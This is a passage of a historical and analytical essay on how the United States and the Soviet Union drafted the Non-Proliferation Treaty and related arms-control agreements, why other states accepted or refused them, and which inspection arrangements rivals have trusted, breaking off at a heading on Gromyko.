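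Nigeria wanted the treaty to take effect only when a majority of UN members had ratified it. Foster said this might delay it by as much as two years. Italy asked for a right to leave after 25 years without having to give a reason, but did not get it. Sweden pointed out that a non-nuclear state exporting uranium to a nuclear power could unknowingly supply a weapons programme. It wanted inspectors to follow such exports, but the co-chairmen left that out.

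They also kept a veto over amendments, which need the approval of every nuclear power in the treaty and every party on the IAEA's board. India's delegate called this a "double veto", and the treaty has never been amended.

The co-chairmen presented the last Geneva draft on 11 March 1968, which left the committee only four days before the session was due to end. According to the *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Seventy-Ninth Meeting* (1968), Italy's delegate complained on 14 March that the text left out some proposals that many countries supported.

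### India and Brazil object

V. C. Trivedi, India's delegate, said on 28 September 1967 that there could be no balance "between a platitude on the one hand and a prohibition on the other" (*Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Fourth Meeting*, 1967). He was contrasting the wish for disarmament in the preamble with Article II, which stopped India from making a single bomb and, in his words, gave the nuclear powers "a licence" to make more.

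Trivedi proposed that every party, nuclear or not, undertake to make no more nuclear weapons. He also wanted inspection to apply to every party, and thought the drafters could achieve this by deleting the words "non-nuclear-weapon States" from the article on safeguards. He reminded the Americans that until recently they had treated an end to the production of bomb material as the first step. He opposed any ban on peaceful nuclear explosions, since India was willing to accept inspection of them if other countries did too.

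He also complained about China, which had already said it would not sign. China believed that the spread of nuclear weapons would encourage revolutionary peoples, and nothing in the treaty would stop it from passing them on to other countries. If India signed, it would give up the bomb while its hostile neighbour remained free to build more.

Foster told the committee in March 1968 that India was really complaining that the treaty was not a "full-fledged measure of nuclear disarmament". Trivedi's successor, M. A. Husain, replied the next day that India had never taken an "all or nothing" position. It had asked the nuclear powers to stop production, which would not require them to destroy any weapons. He repeated that Article VI was "an imperfect obligation with no sanction behind it". Castañeda had also used the word "imperfect" six months earlier, when he recommended the idea.

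Husain was right about the text, but better wording probably would not have brought India in. Trivedi had said in September that if the nuclear powers would not accept a programme of disarmament, India wanted a separate article affirming their resolve to disarm, tied to the review conference. The final treaty comes fairly close to that. Yet in December 1967 Prime Minister Indira Gandhi told Canada's high commissioner, James George, that she had to keep the nuclear option open "with China at her back, and Pakistan lurking on the sidelines", according to the American embassy's report of his account. Husain's internal note *NPT and Security Assurances* (April 1968) describes discrimination as India's main "publically stated" objection, which suggests that he knew of others.

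Brazil's objection was narrower. At a private meeting of the non-aligned delegations in June 1967, Silveira admitted that they could not hope for an "exact" balance, but asked whether they were ready to sign a treaty that put no obligations on the nuclear powers, according to the Wilson Center's *Non-Aligned Meeting* (1967). Brazil cared most about technology. Its delegate in 1968, J. A. de Araujo Castro, wanted a "fair and equitable" treaty that would encourage nuclear energy "in all its forms", which for Brazil included nuclear explosions for engineering.

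Brazil also argued that Latin American states deserved credit for the regional ban on nuclear weapons they had already signed, which Brazil read as allowing peaceful explosions. A Brazilian ambassador told American officials in May 1968 that the NPT would put his country "under a technological freeze for 25 years". The two powers could not permit peaceful explosions without wrecking the treaty, because a country free to make nuclear explosives for digging canals would in practice have had the bomb.

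### A guarantee outside the treaty

States that gave up nuclear weapons wanted some protection. They asked for a promise that nuclear powers would not use the weapons against them, or for a promise of help if somebody did, but the treaty contains neither.

The two powers could not agree on a promise not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear parties to the treaty. Foster proposed protecting any such party unless it was taking part in an attack supported by a nuclear-armed state. In February 1968 the Soviet diplomat Yuli Vorontsov rejected this formula because it would have barred a Soviet nuclear strike on West Germany, where American nuclear weapons were stationed. The Soviet Union wanted the promise to exclude countries that hosted such weapons. The United States would not treat those allies worse than others, and its Joint Chiefs of Staff did not want to set any precedent for limiting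 American nuclear options.

The two powers and Britain instead put a promise of help into a Security Council resolution. The Council adopted Resolution 255 on 19 June 1968 by ten votes to none. The Council recognised that a nuclear attack or threat against a non-nuclear state would require it, and especially its nuclear members, to act immediately under the UN Charter. It also welcomed the three governments' stated intention to help any victim that had joined the treaty.

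The security assurance added little to the Charter, and a permanent member that carried out a nuclear attack could veto any response. The government in Beijing had no veto in 1968, because Taiwan held China's seat, but it gained one in 1971. India, Brazil, Pakistan, Algeria and France abstained. Trivedi had said earlier that "security assurances or guarantees are not the same thing as security." In Geneva, the Italian delegate had wanted the Assembly to know that the committee had been unable to discuss the draft resolution at all.

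### The vote and the signatures

The two powers campaigned hard before the Assembly voted. In March 1968 Moscow sent envoys to several countries to discuss the draft, as the title of the Wilson Center's *Instructions to the Soviet representatives being sent to several countries* (1968) indicates. In April American officials planned to isolate "near-nuclear" states such as India from the large majority that had no prospect of building a bomb. *NPT@50*, from the Indian defence research institute IDSA, accuses the superpowers of dividing the non-nuclear states, and the American plan supports this charge. On 17 May Secretary of State Dean Rusk and a Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, agreed that they could accept minor amendments that would win more votes.

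On 12 June 1968 the Assembly commended the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against it. Of the eight non-aligned members of the Geneva committee, Ethiopia, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and Egypt voted in favour, while Brazil, Burma and India abstained. A vote in favour did not commit a government to join, and Israel, which voted yes, has never signed.

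More than 50 states signed on 1 July, but some of the most important, including West Germany, Japan and Italy, did not. West Germany and Italy signed in 1969 and ratified in 1975, and Japan ratified in 1976. Australia's prime minister, John Gorton, did not want to give up the nuclear option for 25 years, and Australia ratified only in 1973, under a Labor government. The treaty took effect in March 1970.

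France and China stayed out until 1992. They had to give up little by joining, since both had tested a bomb before the cut-off date and could keep their weapons. South Africa secretly built six bombs, dismantled them, and joined in 1991. Argentina followed in 1995, Brazil in 1998 and Cuba in 2002. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. North Korea joined in 1985 and announced its withdrawal in 2003.

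### Article VI at the review conferences

In January 1968 the British minister Fred Mulley warned that "without some progress in disarmament the non-proliferation treaty will not last", according to the *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Fifty-Eighth Meeting* (1968). Burns had predicted a few months earlier that capable states would start to leave unless the nuclear powers began to cut their arsenals within a few years. Both were wrong about the timing, since the world's stock of nuclear warheads grew until 1986, when it reached about 70,000, and no state left the treaty because of this growth.

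Governments have instead argued about Article VI at the conferences that Sweden, Romania and Britain helped to shape. The nuclear powers point out that the article requires negotiations, not results, and cite the reductions since 1986, which have brought the total down to about 12,000 warheads. American officials have sometimes added, correctly, that the duty to negotiate falls on every party, which Burns noticed as soon as he read the January draft.

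Many non-nuclear states answer that a promise to negotiate in good faith means little if the talks need not produce an agreement. The International Court of Justice supported them in a 1996 advisory opinion, which held unanimously that states must pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament and "bring [them] to a conclusion". The drafting history favours the nuclear powers, because the co-chairmen had deleted the undertaking to arrive at agreements that Mexico proposed. The court in effect restored a similar obligation, though its opinion is not binding.

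The nuclear powers have sometimes made concessions. In 2000 they accepted an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals, and in 2010 all the parties adopted a plan of 64 actions, but they set no deadline for disarmament either time. The conferences of 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed document, though the disputes that finally blocked agreement were about the Middle East in 2015 and Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear plant in 2022. Frustration with Article VI also led 122 states to adopt a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons in 2017, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

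The nuclear powers had a weaker case at the next conference, which opened in New York on 27 April 2026, than at the previous one. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had expired in February, and China's arsenal had grown to at least 600 warheads by 2025. Even on their own reading of Article VI, the nuclear powers promised to negotiate, so they can defend slow disarmament more easily than a long period without negotiations.

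### Why most states joined

The concessions explain part of the treaty's success. Mexico and Sweden, which shaped the text, both voted for it and ratified it early. The last changes to Articles IV and V came while the two powers were collecting votes, and American and Soviet officials said privately that they accepted amendments to win those votes.

Nigeria signed on the first day and ratified within three months, even though the co-chairmen had refused several of its proposals. It was also fighting a civil war with arms from Britain and the Soviet Union, two of the treaty's three sponsors. West Germany received repeated assurances that the treaty would not weaken NATO, and President Lyndon Johnson used the signing ceremony to reaffirm American defence commitments. The Soviet Union put what a Japanese official called "heavy pressure" on Tokyo. Most other signatories had no prospect of building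 nuclear weapons, and in return for renouncing them they received a promise that their neighbours would not build them either.

Pressure did not always work. Canada warned Indira Gandhi that India could lose Canadian aid and nuclear cooperation if it refused to sign the treaty, but she still refused.

It is harder to credit the concessions of 1968 for the states that joined late. Brazil joined in 1998 under the same articles it had rejected 30 years earlier. By then its military rulers had left power and its rivalry with Argentina had faded. Because the treaty was permanent, such a country could still join once its reasons for refusing had gone. This supports the claim that an agreement open to all states can outlast a government's objections.

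The NPT is therefore good evidence that two rivals can write the core of a treaty and still win broad acceptance, if other governments have a formal chance to amend the rest and most of them do not badly want what it forbids. It does not show whether the August draft would have won 95 votes unchanged, because the two powers never put that draft to a vote. Their concessions did little to win over the states with the strongest reasons to want a bomb. India, Pakistan and Israel each faced enemies that the treaty did not disarm, and a better Article VI would probably not have changed their minds.

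## Why some jointly drafted treaties were accepted and others refused

Besides the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Washington and Moscow wrote six agreements and proposals between 1963 and 1979, with very different results. More than 100 governments signed a test ban that they had no chance to amend, but a ban on radiological weapons never became a treaty, even though it would have required almost no government to give anything up.

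| Text | Who drafted it | What others changed | General Assembly vote | Who refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | United States, Soviet Union, Britain | Nothing | None on the text before signature | France, China |
| Seabed Treaty, joint draft 1969 | United States, Soviet Union | Help with inspection, protection for coastal states' claims, a duty to keep negotiating | 104 to 2, with 2 abstentions (1970) | France; Peru and El Salvador voted against |
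| Biological Weapons Convention, parallel drafts 1971 | United States, Soviet Union, after an earlier British draft | A firmer promise to negotiate on chemical weapons | 110 to 0, with 1 abstention (1971) | Israel; France and China until 1984 |
| Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, 1973 | United States, Soviet Union, with secret British help | Nothing | None | Nobody else could join; France objected |
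| Environmental Modification Convention, identical drafts 1975 | United States, Soviet Union | A committee of experts, agreed definitions | 96 to 8, with 30 abstentions (1976) | France, Mexico |
| Radiological weapons proposal, 1979 | United States, Soviet Union | They asked for changes but reached no agreement | None | Sweden and several non-aligned states objected, and no treaty followed |

### France and China turn down the test ban

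American, British and Soviet negotiators finished the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 25 July 1963. It bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each of the three sponsors kept a veto over amendments. In January 1991 a group of parties that included Mexico and Indonesia used their right to call an amendment conference to try to extend the ban to underground tests. The United States, which could veto the change, opposed it, and the treaty was not amended.

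President Charles de Gaulle gave France's answer to the test ban at a press conference on 29 July 1963. He did not mind the two rivals giving up some of their tests, but he said this did nothing to reduce the threat their arsenals posed to the world, and that France would go on arming itself while that threat lasted. French governments wanted disarmament to begin with the missiles, aircraft and submarines that carry the weapons, a step that would have required the two powers to give up far more than the test ban did.

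France also had a practical reason to refuse. It had tested its first bomb only in 1960 and did not yet have a hydrogen bomb. Just before the treaty was ready, President Kennedy wrote to de Gaulle and offered to discuss other ways for France to get the technical knowledge it expected from its tests. De Gaulle declined, since the French deterrent was meant to be independent of the United States.

The Chinese government called the treaty "a big fraud" in a statement on 31 July. It objected that the three powers could still test underground and make, stockpile and use nuclear weapons, while the countries they threatened, including China, would lose the means to defend themselves. Premier Zhou Enlai then wrote to the world's heads of government, proposing a conference of all countries to ban and completely destroy nuclear weapons. In August Beijing disclosed that in 1959 the Soviet Union had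 torn up a secret agreement to help China build a bomb. To Beijing, the treaty looked like another step in the Soviet policy of denying China nuclear weapons.

China had a stake in its complaint, since it tested its first bomb above ground in October 1964, but the complaint was partly accurate. The United States and the Soviet Union moved their nuclear tests underground, and each carried out more of them after 1963 than before.

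France and China never signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. France stopped testing in the atmosphere in 1974, after Australia and New Zealand took it to the International Court of Justice, and China stopped in 1980. The court held that France was bound by its public statements that it would stop. France thus took on a duty much like the one in the treaty through its own declaration, without accepting a text that others had written.

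### Did the non-aligned eight produce the test ban?

On 16 April 1962 the eight non-aligned delegations in Geneva, whose admirers sometimes credit them with the test ban, submitted a joint memorandum meant to end the dispute over inspection. They suggested using national networks of observation posts and setting up an international commission of scientists to assess the readings. If the commission could not explain a suspicious event, the country concerned could "invite" it to visit the site.

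Both sides could accept the memorandum as a basis for talks because they read the word "invite" differently. Soviet officials took it to mean that a country could refuse a visit, while American officials thought a country under suspicion would have to agree to one. The eight never issued a common interpretation.

Their ideas reached a draft treaty. In August 1962 the United States and Britain tabled two texts in Geneva. One would have banned all nuclear tests and provided for an international scientific commission. The other would have banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, without a commission or inspections. The first text failed because the Soviet Union and the Western powers could not agree on how many inspections to allow each year. By early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev was offering two or three and the Americans wanted seven. The treaty that the United States, Britain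 and the Soviet Union signed that summer grew out of the second text.

The idea of a partial ban was also older than the memorandum. Dwight Eisenhower had suggested a ban on atmospheric tests in 1959, and Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had done so in September 1961. Moscow turned both offers down. The main change by July 1963 was in the Soviet position, after the Cuban missile crisis and during an open break with China.

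The eight non-aligned states can plausibly be credited with keeping up pressure for a nuclear test ban. In November 1962 the General Assembly endorsed their memorandum. If the powers could not agree on a full ban, the Assembly wanted an immediate ban on tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, along with a suspension of underground tests. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain eventually adopted the partial ban but ignored the suspension. The non-aligned states probably made a partial treaty easier to present as a step the world had asked for, but their memorandum did not produce it.

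### The seabed, germs and the weather

When the seabed talks began in 1969, the Soviet Union wanted to ban all military uses of the sea floor, while the United States wanted to ban only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction there. In October they agreed on a joint draft that followed the American position. That December, the General Assembly declined to endorse the draft and sent it back to Geneva.

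Coastal states worried that foreign inspectors would use the treaty to pry near their shores, and smaller states pointed out that they had no means of inspecting the deep sea. After Canada and others pressed these points, the final text allowed a state to seek help with an inspection from another party or through the UN. It also protected existing claims under the law of the sea, and Sweden obtained an article that obliges the parties to keep negotiating about seabed arms. Unlike the NPT, the treaty gives no great power a veto over amendments.

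These changes satisfied nearly every government. Peru and El Salvador, which claimed rights over the sea out to 200 nautical miles, voted against the treaty. Ecuador, which had a similar claim, abstained, as did France. The three Latin American governments objected to what the treaty might imply about their waters, not to its ban on seabed weapons.

Britain wrote the first draft of a treaty on biological weapons in 1969. It would have banned the use of these weapons as well as their possession, and would have had the UN Secretary-General investigate alleged attacks. In August 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts that left out both features. Non-aligned delegations cared most about chemical weapons, which the two powers had set aside for later, and they got a firmer commitment to negotiate a ban on those, although that treaty took another 21 years.

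No government voted against the biological convention. France abstained because the text had no provision for international control, then passed a domestic law banning the weapons in 1972. When China joined in 1984, it too listed the lack of verification among the convention's defects. The secret Soviet germ weapons programme later showed that their concern was justified.

The Environmental Modification Convention bans hostile uses of techniques that change the weather, the oceans or other natural processes. It followed the disclosure that the United States had seeded clouds over the Ho Chi Minh trail to wash out North Vietnamese supply routes. The two powers' identical drafts of August 1975 covered only techniques with "widespread, long-lasting or severe" effects. Delegates in Geneva negotiated an understanding that "widespread" meant an area of several hundred square kilometres, "long-lasting"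 a period of months or about a season, and "severe" serious or significant harm to people, natural resources or the economy.

Mexico objected that a ban with this threshold implied permission for everything below it. The drafters added a consultative committee of experts but kept the threshold. The Geneva committee forwarded the text to the Assembly despite the objections, and Mexico was one of eight states to vote against it. Fewer than 80 states have joined, compared with more than 180 for the biological convention.

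### An agreement with only two seats

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War in June 1973. Brezhnev had wanted the two countries to promise not to use nuclear weapons against each other. NATO members would have objected, because the alliance's plans for defending Western Europe relied on the threat of American nuclear weapons. Henry Kissinger quietly asked a British diplomat, Thomas Brimelow, to help rewrite the text, and Brimelow turned the promise into a set of conditions and consultations.

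London therefore had more influence on this bilateral agreement than it would probably have had on a multilateral one, and France had none. The French suspected a condominium partly because the text let the two powers consult over other countries' quarrels. The way the agreement was negotiated was at least as offensive, since allies whose security was at stake learned the contents late or through favours. France also had no chance to refuse to join, as it would have had with an open treaty.

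### The end of the joint chairmanship

By the mid-1970s, few of the other delegations in Geneva defended the arrangement that made the United States and the Soviet Union permanent co-chairmen. In 1976 Alva Myrdal, Sweden's former negotiator there, published a book on disarmament with the subtitle *How the United States and Russia Run the World*. France and China were still staying away, and neither was likely to join a body that Washington and Moscow chaired.

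The General Assembly held its first special session on disarmament in May and June 1978. The session's final document, adopted by consensus, replaced the Geneva committee with a new Committee on Disarmament, open to all five nuclear powers and 32 to 35 other states. The chair would rotate monthly among members, and the committee would decide by consensus. Non-members could submit proposals. France took its seat when the committee first met in January 1979, and China followed a year later. The committee is now called the Conference on Disarmament.

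The old committee had not voted either, but its co-chairmen could decide that a text was ready and send it to the Assembly over a minority's objections, as they had with the weather convention. The new rules ended the two superpowers' special position and gave every member something like a veto, since any one of them could hold a text back.

The radiological weapons proposal was the first joint American-Soviet text to go through the new procedure. In July 1979 the two governments submitted the main elements of a treaty against devices that spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Non-aligned delegates disliked that the definition excluded nuclear weapons, because this seemed to them to treat those weapons as legitimate. Sweden argued that an attack on a nuclear power station would release far more radiation than any such device and wanted the treaty to cover it. Israel's bombing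 of an Iraqi reactor in June 1981 made that demand harder to drop. The talks continued into the 1990s without producing a treaty.

The new rules explain only part of this failure. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan five months after the joint proposal, and the two sponsors stopped pressing for it together. The new body did complete the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992. But in 1996, India blocked a nearly finished treaty there that would have banned all nuclear tests. Australia took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it 158 to 3. The treaty still has not entered into force, because every state on a list that includes India must ratify it first.

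### A cartel that needs willing members

*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, 2015) tries to explain why two enemies could build a regime that so many other states joined. It combines two older accounts of the NPT. In one, the treaty is a grand bargain: most states give up the bomb in return for nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament. In the other, it is a cartel: the nuclear powers keep newcomers out by force and threats. Coe and Vaynman think neither account explains the regime without the other.

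They argue that most states would rather live in a world with few nuclear powers than in one with many, and will renounce the bomb if their neighbours do. A few states want it whatever the others do. If those few succeed, their neighbours have reason to follow, and the bargain collapses. They conclude that the superpowers have to coerce those few, and can do so only because most of the others comply willingly.

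An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose each superpower gains 50 units a year from a world with few nuclear powers, and restraining one determined state takes 10 units a year. Restraining three such states would take 30 units for a joint gain of 100, but restraining 15 would take 150, so the superpowers would do better to give up.

The two powers also have to act together. If Washington alone punished one of its clients for seeking a bomb, Moscow could offer that client protection and gain an ally. Coe and Vaynman call this cooperation "collusion" because the two governments arranged it in private, sometimes disguised it, and acted at the expense of particular states.

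They attribute the timing to events inside the alliances. Until well into the 1960s, each superpower saw advantages in letting selected clients have nuclear weapons. Then France, with its own bomb, became a difficult ally for Washington, and China became something worse for Moscow. Both superpowers concluded that nuclear allies were more trouble than they had thought.

Coe and Vaynman tested the theory with data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the NPT or comply with it. They report that the reactions fit their predictions, and conclude that the regime has substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons. Earlier statistical studies had found no such effect. Their historical evidence includes both superpowers responding to suspicious nuclear activity, pressing states to accept the treaty, and declining to assist or reassure states that were seeking a bomb. The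 Soviet warning about South Africa's test site in 1977 is an example of this kind of conduct.

Four scholars assessed the theory in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux, Macdonald and colleagues, 2017). The historian Hal Brands favoured the theory and highlighted one part of its mechanism, the expectation that the great powers will stop a state's rivals from getting the bomb. Without that expectation, a government that renounces nuclear weapons may put itself at a disadvantage.

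Leopoldo Nuti, a historian at Roma Tre University, believed that the superpowers came together because the Soviet Union became able to strike the United States in the 1960s, not because of French and Chinese troublemaking. He thought Soviet leaders had worried about West Germany all along, but that once both superpowers were vulnerable, they had to stabilise Europe, which required, among other things, a treaty to keep nuclear weapons from the Germans.

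Nuti's best evidence concerns India. He cites Balazs Szalontai, who found a document in which a Soviet diplomat at the UN said that the NPT was directed against West Germany, and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension. When India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Moscow did not criticise it. By then West Germany had signed the treaty, and a nuclear India might be useful against China. If the cartel's members enforced the rules only where their own security was at stake, the cartel was much weaker than the theory describes.

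The American record has similar gaps. Brands recalls that after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, said Washington still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being". Kaplow (2015) points out that under the nuclear regime, states nearly always decide for themselves whether to punish a violator. He thinks they consider whether pressure is likely to work on that violator and how much harm would come from letting the violation continue. A finding about how superpowers react on average can still be true despite these exceptions, but the exceptions matter more than their number suggests because they include India and Pakistan, two of the very few states that built a bomb outside the treaty.

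Julia Macdonald, another of the forum's reviewers, asked whether the theory would hold outside a world of two superpowers, and whether China would want to collude with the United States as the Soviet Union had. Recent experience is discouraging. Russia and China now block international pressure on Iran and North Korea that they once supported, according to the Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*. The institute, which favours American restraint abroad, says Russian cooperation on Iran began to decline in 2018, when the United States abandoned the nuclear agreement with Tehran, and largely collapsed after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

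The theory depends on willing compliance, which is also under strain. The NPT review conference that opened in April 2026 ended without an agreed document. Its president offered four drafts, but the parties were divided over Iran's obligations. BASIC, a British think tank on nuclear policy, argues that governments increasingly treat the treaty's promises as separable, each insisting on the ones it likes. If BASIC is right, more states may have to be coerced into complying, and the great powers may be less able to agree to do it.

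### Paying some states and punishing others

Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, starts from the differences between the states that the two powers want to recruit. A treaty offers every state the same terms, which saves negotiating time but gives some states more than they needed to join. Separate deals can give each state only what it needs, but the powers have to negotiate each one. Verdier shows that the least burdensome strategy for the powers is often a mixture. States that would lose little by complying join on the treaty's terms, while those that would lose a moderate amount get something extra, such as a defence guarantee. The powers leave out states that would lose a great deal and penalise them for staying out.

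Suppose, for illustration, that the treaty is worth 2 to every state, that complying costs three states 1, 3 and 6 respectively, and that the powers will pay up to 2 to each state that joins.

| Cost of complying | Result from the treaty alone | Extra payment needed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gains 1 | None | Joins on the treaty's terms |
| 3 | Loses 1 | 1 | Joins after a bilateral deal |
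| 6 | Loses 4 | 4, more than the powers will pay | Stays out and faces sanctions |

The powers could instead have made the treaty worth 3 to everyone, and the state with a cost of 3 would have joined without a special deal. But if there were 100 states with a cost of 1 and ten with a cost of 3, raising the treaty's value by 1 for all of them would cost 110, while ten separate payments of 1 would cost 10 plus the cost of negotiating them. The separate deals are cheaper if each one costs less than 10 to negotiate.

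Sanctions on a state that will never join are useful for their effect on other states. If staying out brings a penalty of 1, the state that gives up 3 by joining will join for the treaty alone. The state that gives up 6 still needs 3 more, so it stays out and bears the penalty.

In Verdier's model, a state's loss from complying equals the strength of its rivalry with its neighbour, *z*, minus what it would spend on building the weapons, *c*. If there is a penalty *d* for staying out, the state joins when its total reward is at least *z* − *c* − *d*. For example, with a rivalry of 5, a building cost of 2 and a penalty of 1, the reward must be at least 2.

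A state that has joined may still cheat. If *q* is the chance of cheating undetected, the penalty for being caught must be at least (*z* − *c*) × *q*/(1 − *q*) + *d* to deter it. In the same example, the minimum penalty is 4 if cheats escape half the time and 2 if they escape a quarter of the time, so better inspection can substitute for harsher punishment. A heavier penalty for staying out also brings in reluctant members, whom the powers must then threaten more severely to stop them from cheating.

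Many countries' histories fit this pattern. Mexico, Peru and Senegal had little to lose and ratified quickly. South Korea needed more persuasion. When it planned to buy a French plant that could separate plutonium, the United States threatened to stop supplying fuel and equipment for a reactor under construction there, and promised to keep American troops in the country. Verdier counts India, Pakistan and Israel among the states that were too hard to persuade.

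India's condition for joining was disarmament. The nuclear powers could not meet it, Verdier argues, because giving up most of their weapons would have made their promises to defend other countries less convincing. Countries such as Japan, which had renounced the bomb partly because of those promises, might then have reconsidered, so disarming to win over India could have driven several others away.

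Verdier also tested the argument using the dates when up to 157 countries ratified the NPT. Countries in a lasting rivalry with a neighbour ratified at a rate 41 per cent lower than similar countries without such a rivalry. A defence guarantee from a superpower raised the rate by 71 per cent. Richer and larger countries, which could more easily afford a bomb, were slower to join. The number of countries already in the treaty made no reliable difference, which is evidence against the idea that states joined to conform.

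The exception is the Rio Pact, the defence treaty between the United States and Latin American countries, whose members were less likely to ratify even though they had an American guarantee on paper. The only explanation Verdier suggests is the region's "love-hate relation" with Washington. A more specific explanation is that Brazil wanted to use nuclear explosions for engineering, and a promise of military protection did not help it do that.

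A second test covers the years from 1977 to 1991, when the countries that export nuclear technology stopped coordinating their controls. States then gave up less by refusing to join the NPT, and they ratified it at about half the rate of other years. This fits the theory's prediction, but the matching dates are weak evidence. Most of the eager states had joined by 1977, and the measures of rivalry and wealth may not fully capture how reluctant the remaining ones were.

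Verdier treats the nuclear powers as a single player and leaves their dealings with each other out of the model. Coe and Vaynman's theory explains why the two superpowers would act as one and when they would not. The theories also differ less about what the treaty achieved than their wording suggests. Earlier researchers had found that defence guarantees restrained states and that the treaty's growing membership did not. Verdier replied that the guarantees were part of the regime.

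### Both theories against the six cases

Elisabeth Roehrlich, a historian at the University of Vienna, asked how the 1963 test ban fitted into the story of collusion, and it fits only in part. Kennedy told Averell Harriman, his negotiator in Moscow, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action against it, but Khrushchev was not interested. So the two powers could write a rule together but were not ready to enforce it on a newcomer, which agrees with Coe and Vaynman's dating of the change to later in the decade. More than 100 states therefore accepted the rule without a cartel to enforce it.

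Verdier's sorting works quite well for the test ban. Most signatories had no bombs to test, so they gave up nothing and got less fallout in return. India had a nuclear option but could keep it by testing underground, as it did in 1974. France had much to lose by complying, and Kennedy's offer of technical help was exactly the kind of bilateral inducement the theory describes. After France refused, the United States declined to help with French nuclear forces and in the mid-1960s held up the sale of powerful computers that French weapons designers wanted. The Soviet Union had cut off its nuclear help to China well before the treaty, so the cutoff was not a punishment for refusing to sign.

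The theories are less good at explaining the treaties on the seabed and the weather, which required almost nothing of most states. If obligations were all that mattered, the two should have been about equally popular. But in the Assembly, eight states voted against the weather convention and 30 abstained, while only two voted against the seabed treaty. Verdier could answer that a treaty with little to offer attracts few members even when joining requires little of them, and that the powers cared too little about the weather to offer other states more. That is plausible, but Mexico objected on principle. It thought that the text would make some environmental warfare lawful, and a better offer to Mexico would not have changed that.

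Other states seem to have cared more about what they gained from a treaty than about whether they could amend it. They had a say in the weather convention but were lukewarm about it, and they signed the test ban in large numbers despite having no say in it. The test ban meant less radioactive fallout, which was worth having on almost any terms, and it also required the two powers to give something up.

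France's refusals are hard to explain by the burden of complying. It had no plans to put weapons on the seabed and had banned germ weapons by its own law, yet it stayed out of both treaties at first and has never joined the seabed treaty. French governments had real complaints about verification. They also seem to have disliked accepting rules from a committee with two permanent chairmen, and they took their seat in Geneva as soon as the permanent chairmanships ended.

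Both theories describe powers that watch for cheating by others, but they leave out the danger that one of those powers will itself cheat. The Soviet Union helped draft the biological convention and violated it on an enormous scale. States that had no part in the drafting could do little about it, because the two powers had dropped the British proposal for UN investigations and the Soviet Union could veto any Security Council inquiry.

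Verdier assumes that the powers control the agenda, so other states can only accept or reject what they offer. The joint chairmanship nearly gave them that control. They no longer held the chairmanship when they submitted the radiological proposal in 1979, so governments with nothing to lose by complying could hold out for something else they wanted, such as a ban on attacking nuclear power stations.

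## Whose inspectors rivals and other states will trust

The Soviet Union could break the Biological Weapons Convention for years partly because the treaty gave no one the right to enter Soviet laboratories. Governments that agree to inspections must also decide whose staff will carry them out. They have tried or drafted at least five arrangements since 1946, and the first and most international of these was never set up.

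| Arrangement | Who would inspect | What they could see | Who judged a breach | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | A world authority that also owned the dangerous plants | Everything, down to uranium deposits | The authority and the UN, with no veto on punishment | Never set up |
| Missile treaty, 1987 | Americans and Soviets, at each other's sites | Bases and the outside of missiles, but no warheads | Each government | Both sides destroyed their missiles; inspections ended in 2001 |
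| Argentina and Brazil, 1991 | Each other's nationals, then the IAEA as well | Nuclear material, but not all the machinery | The two governments, and the IAEA's board | Still running |
| Euratom, 1957, with the IAEA from 1977 | European officials, then the IAEA as well | Civil nuclear material | The European Commission for companies, the IAEA's board for states | Still running |
| Trilateral Initiative, 1996 to 2002 | The IAEA, using sealed instruments | A red or green light | The IAEA would have drawn its own conclusions | Never applied |

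### An authority that would own the mines

The UN General Assembly set up an Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946, five months after the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. To prepare the American position, Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson turned to a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of the board's ideas.

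A reactor that generates power also makes plutonium, which can be used in a bomb. If rival countries ran such reactors, inspectors would have to catch them diverting the plutonium. The consultants concluded that no system of inspection alone could give reasonable security against that, according to Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

The consultants wanted an international agency to own the world's uranium mines and run the plutonium-producing reactors itself. A government that opened its own mine would then be breaking the rules whatever it meant to do with the uranium, so inspectors would only have to find the mine. The agency would also do its own research, because the consultants feared that a mere police force would soon know too little to recognise new dangers and that good scientists would not want to work for it.

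President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan. Baruch kept the idea of international ownership and made punishment central. In his speech to the commission on 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the authority's plants. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto them. He argued there would be no time for long debate, because a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months.

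Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would stop making bombs, and dispose of those it had, only once the control system was working. Truman would not give them up without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not build its own, according to the Los Alamos National Laboratory. But Baruch wanted the international authority to survey the world's uranium as one of its earliest tasks, so its geologists would have been travelling around the Soviet Union while the United States still had its bombs.

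### Gromyko reverses the order

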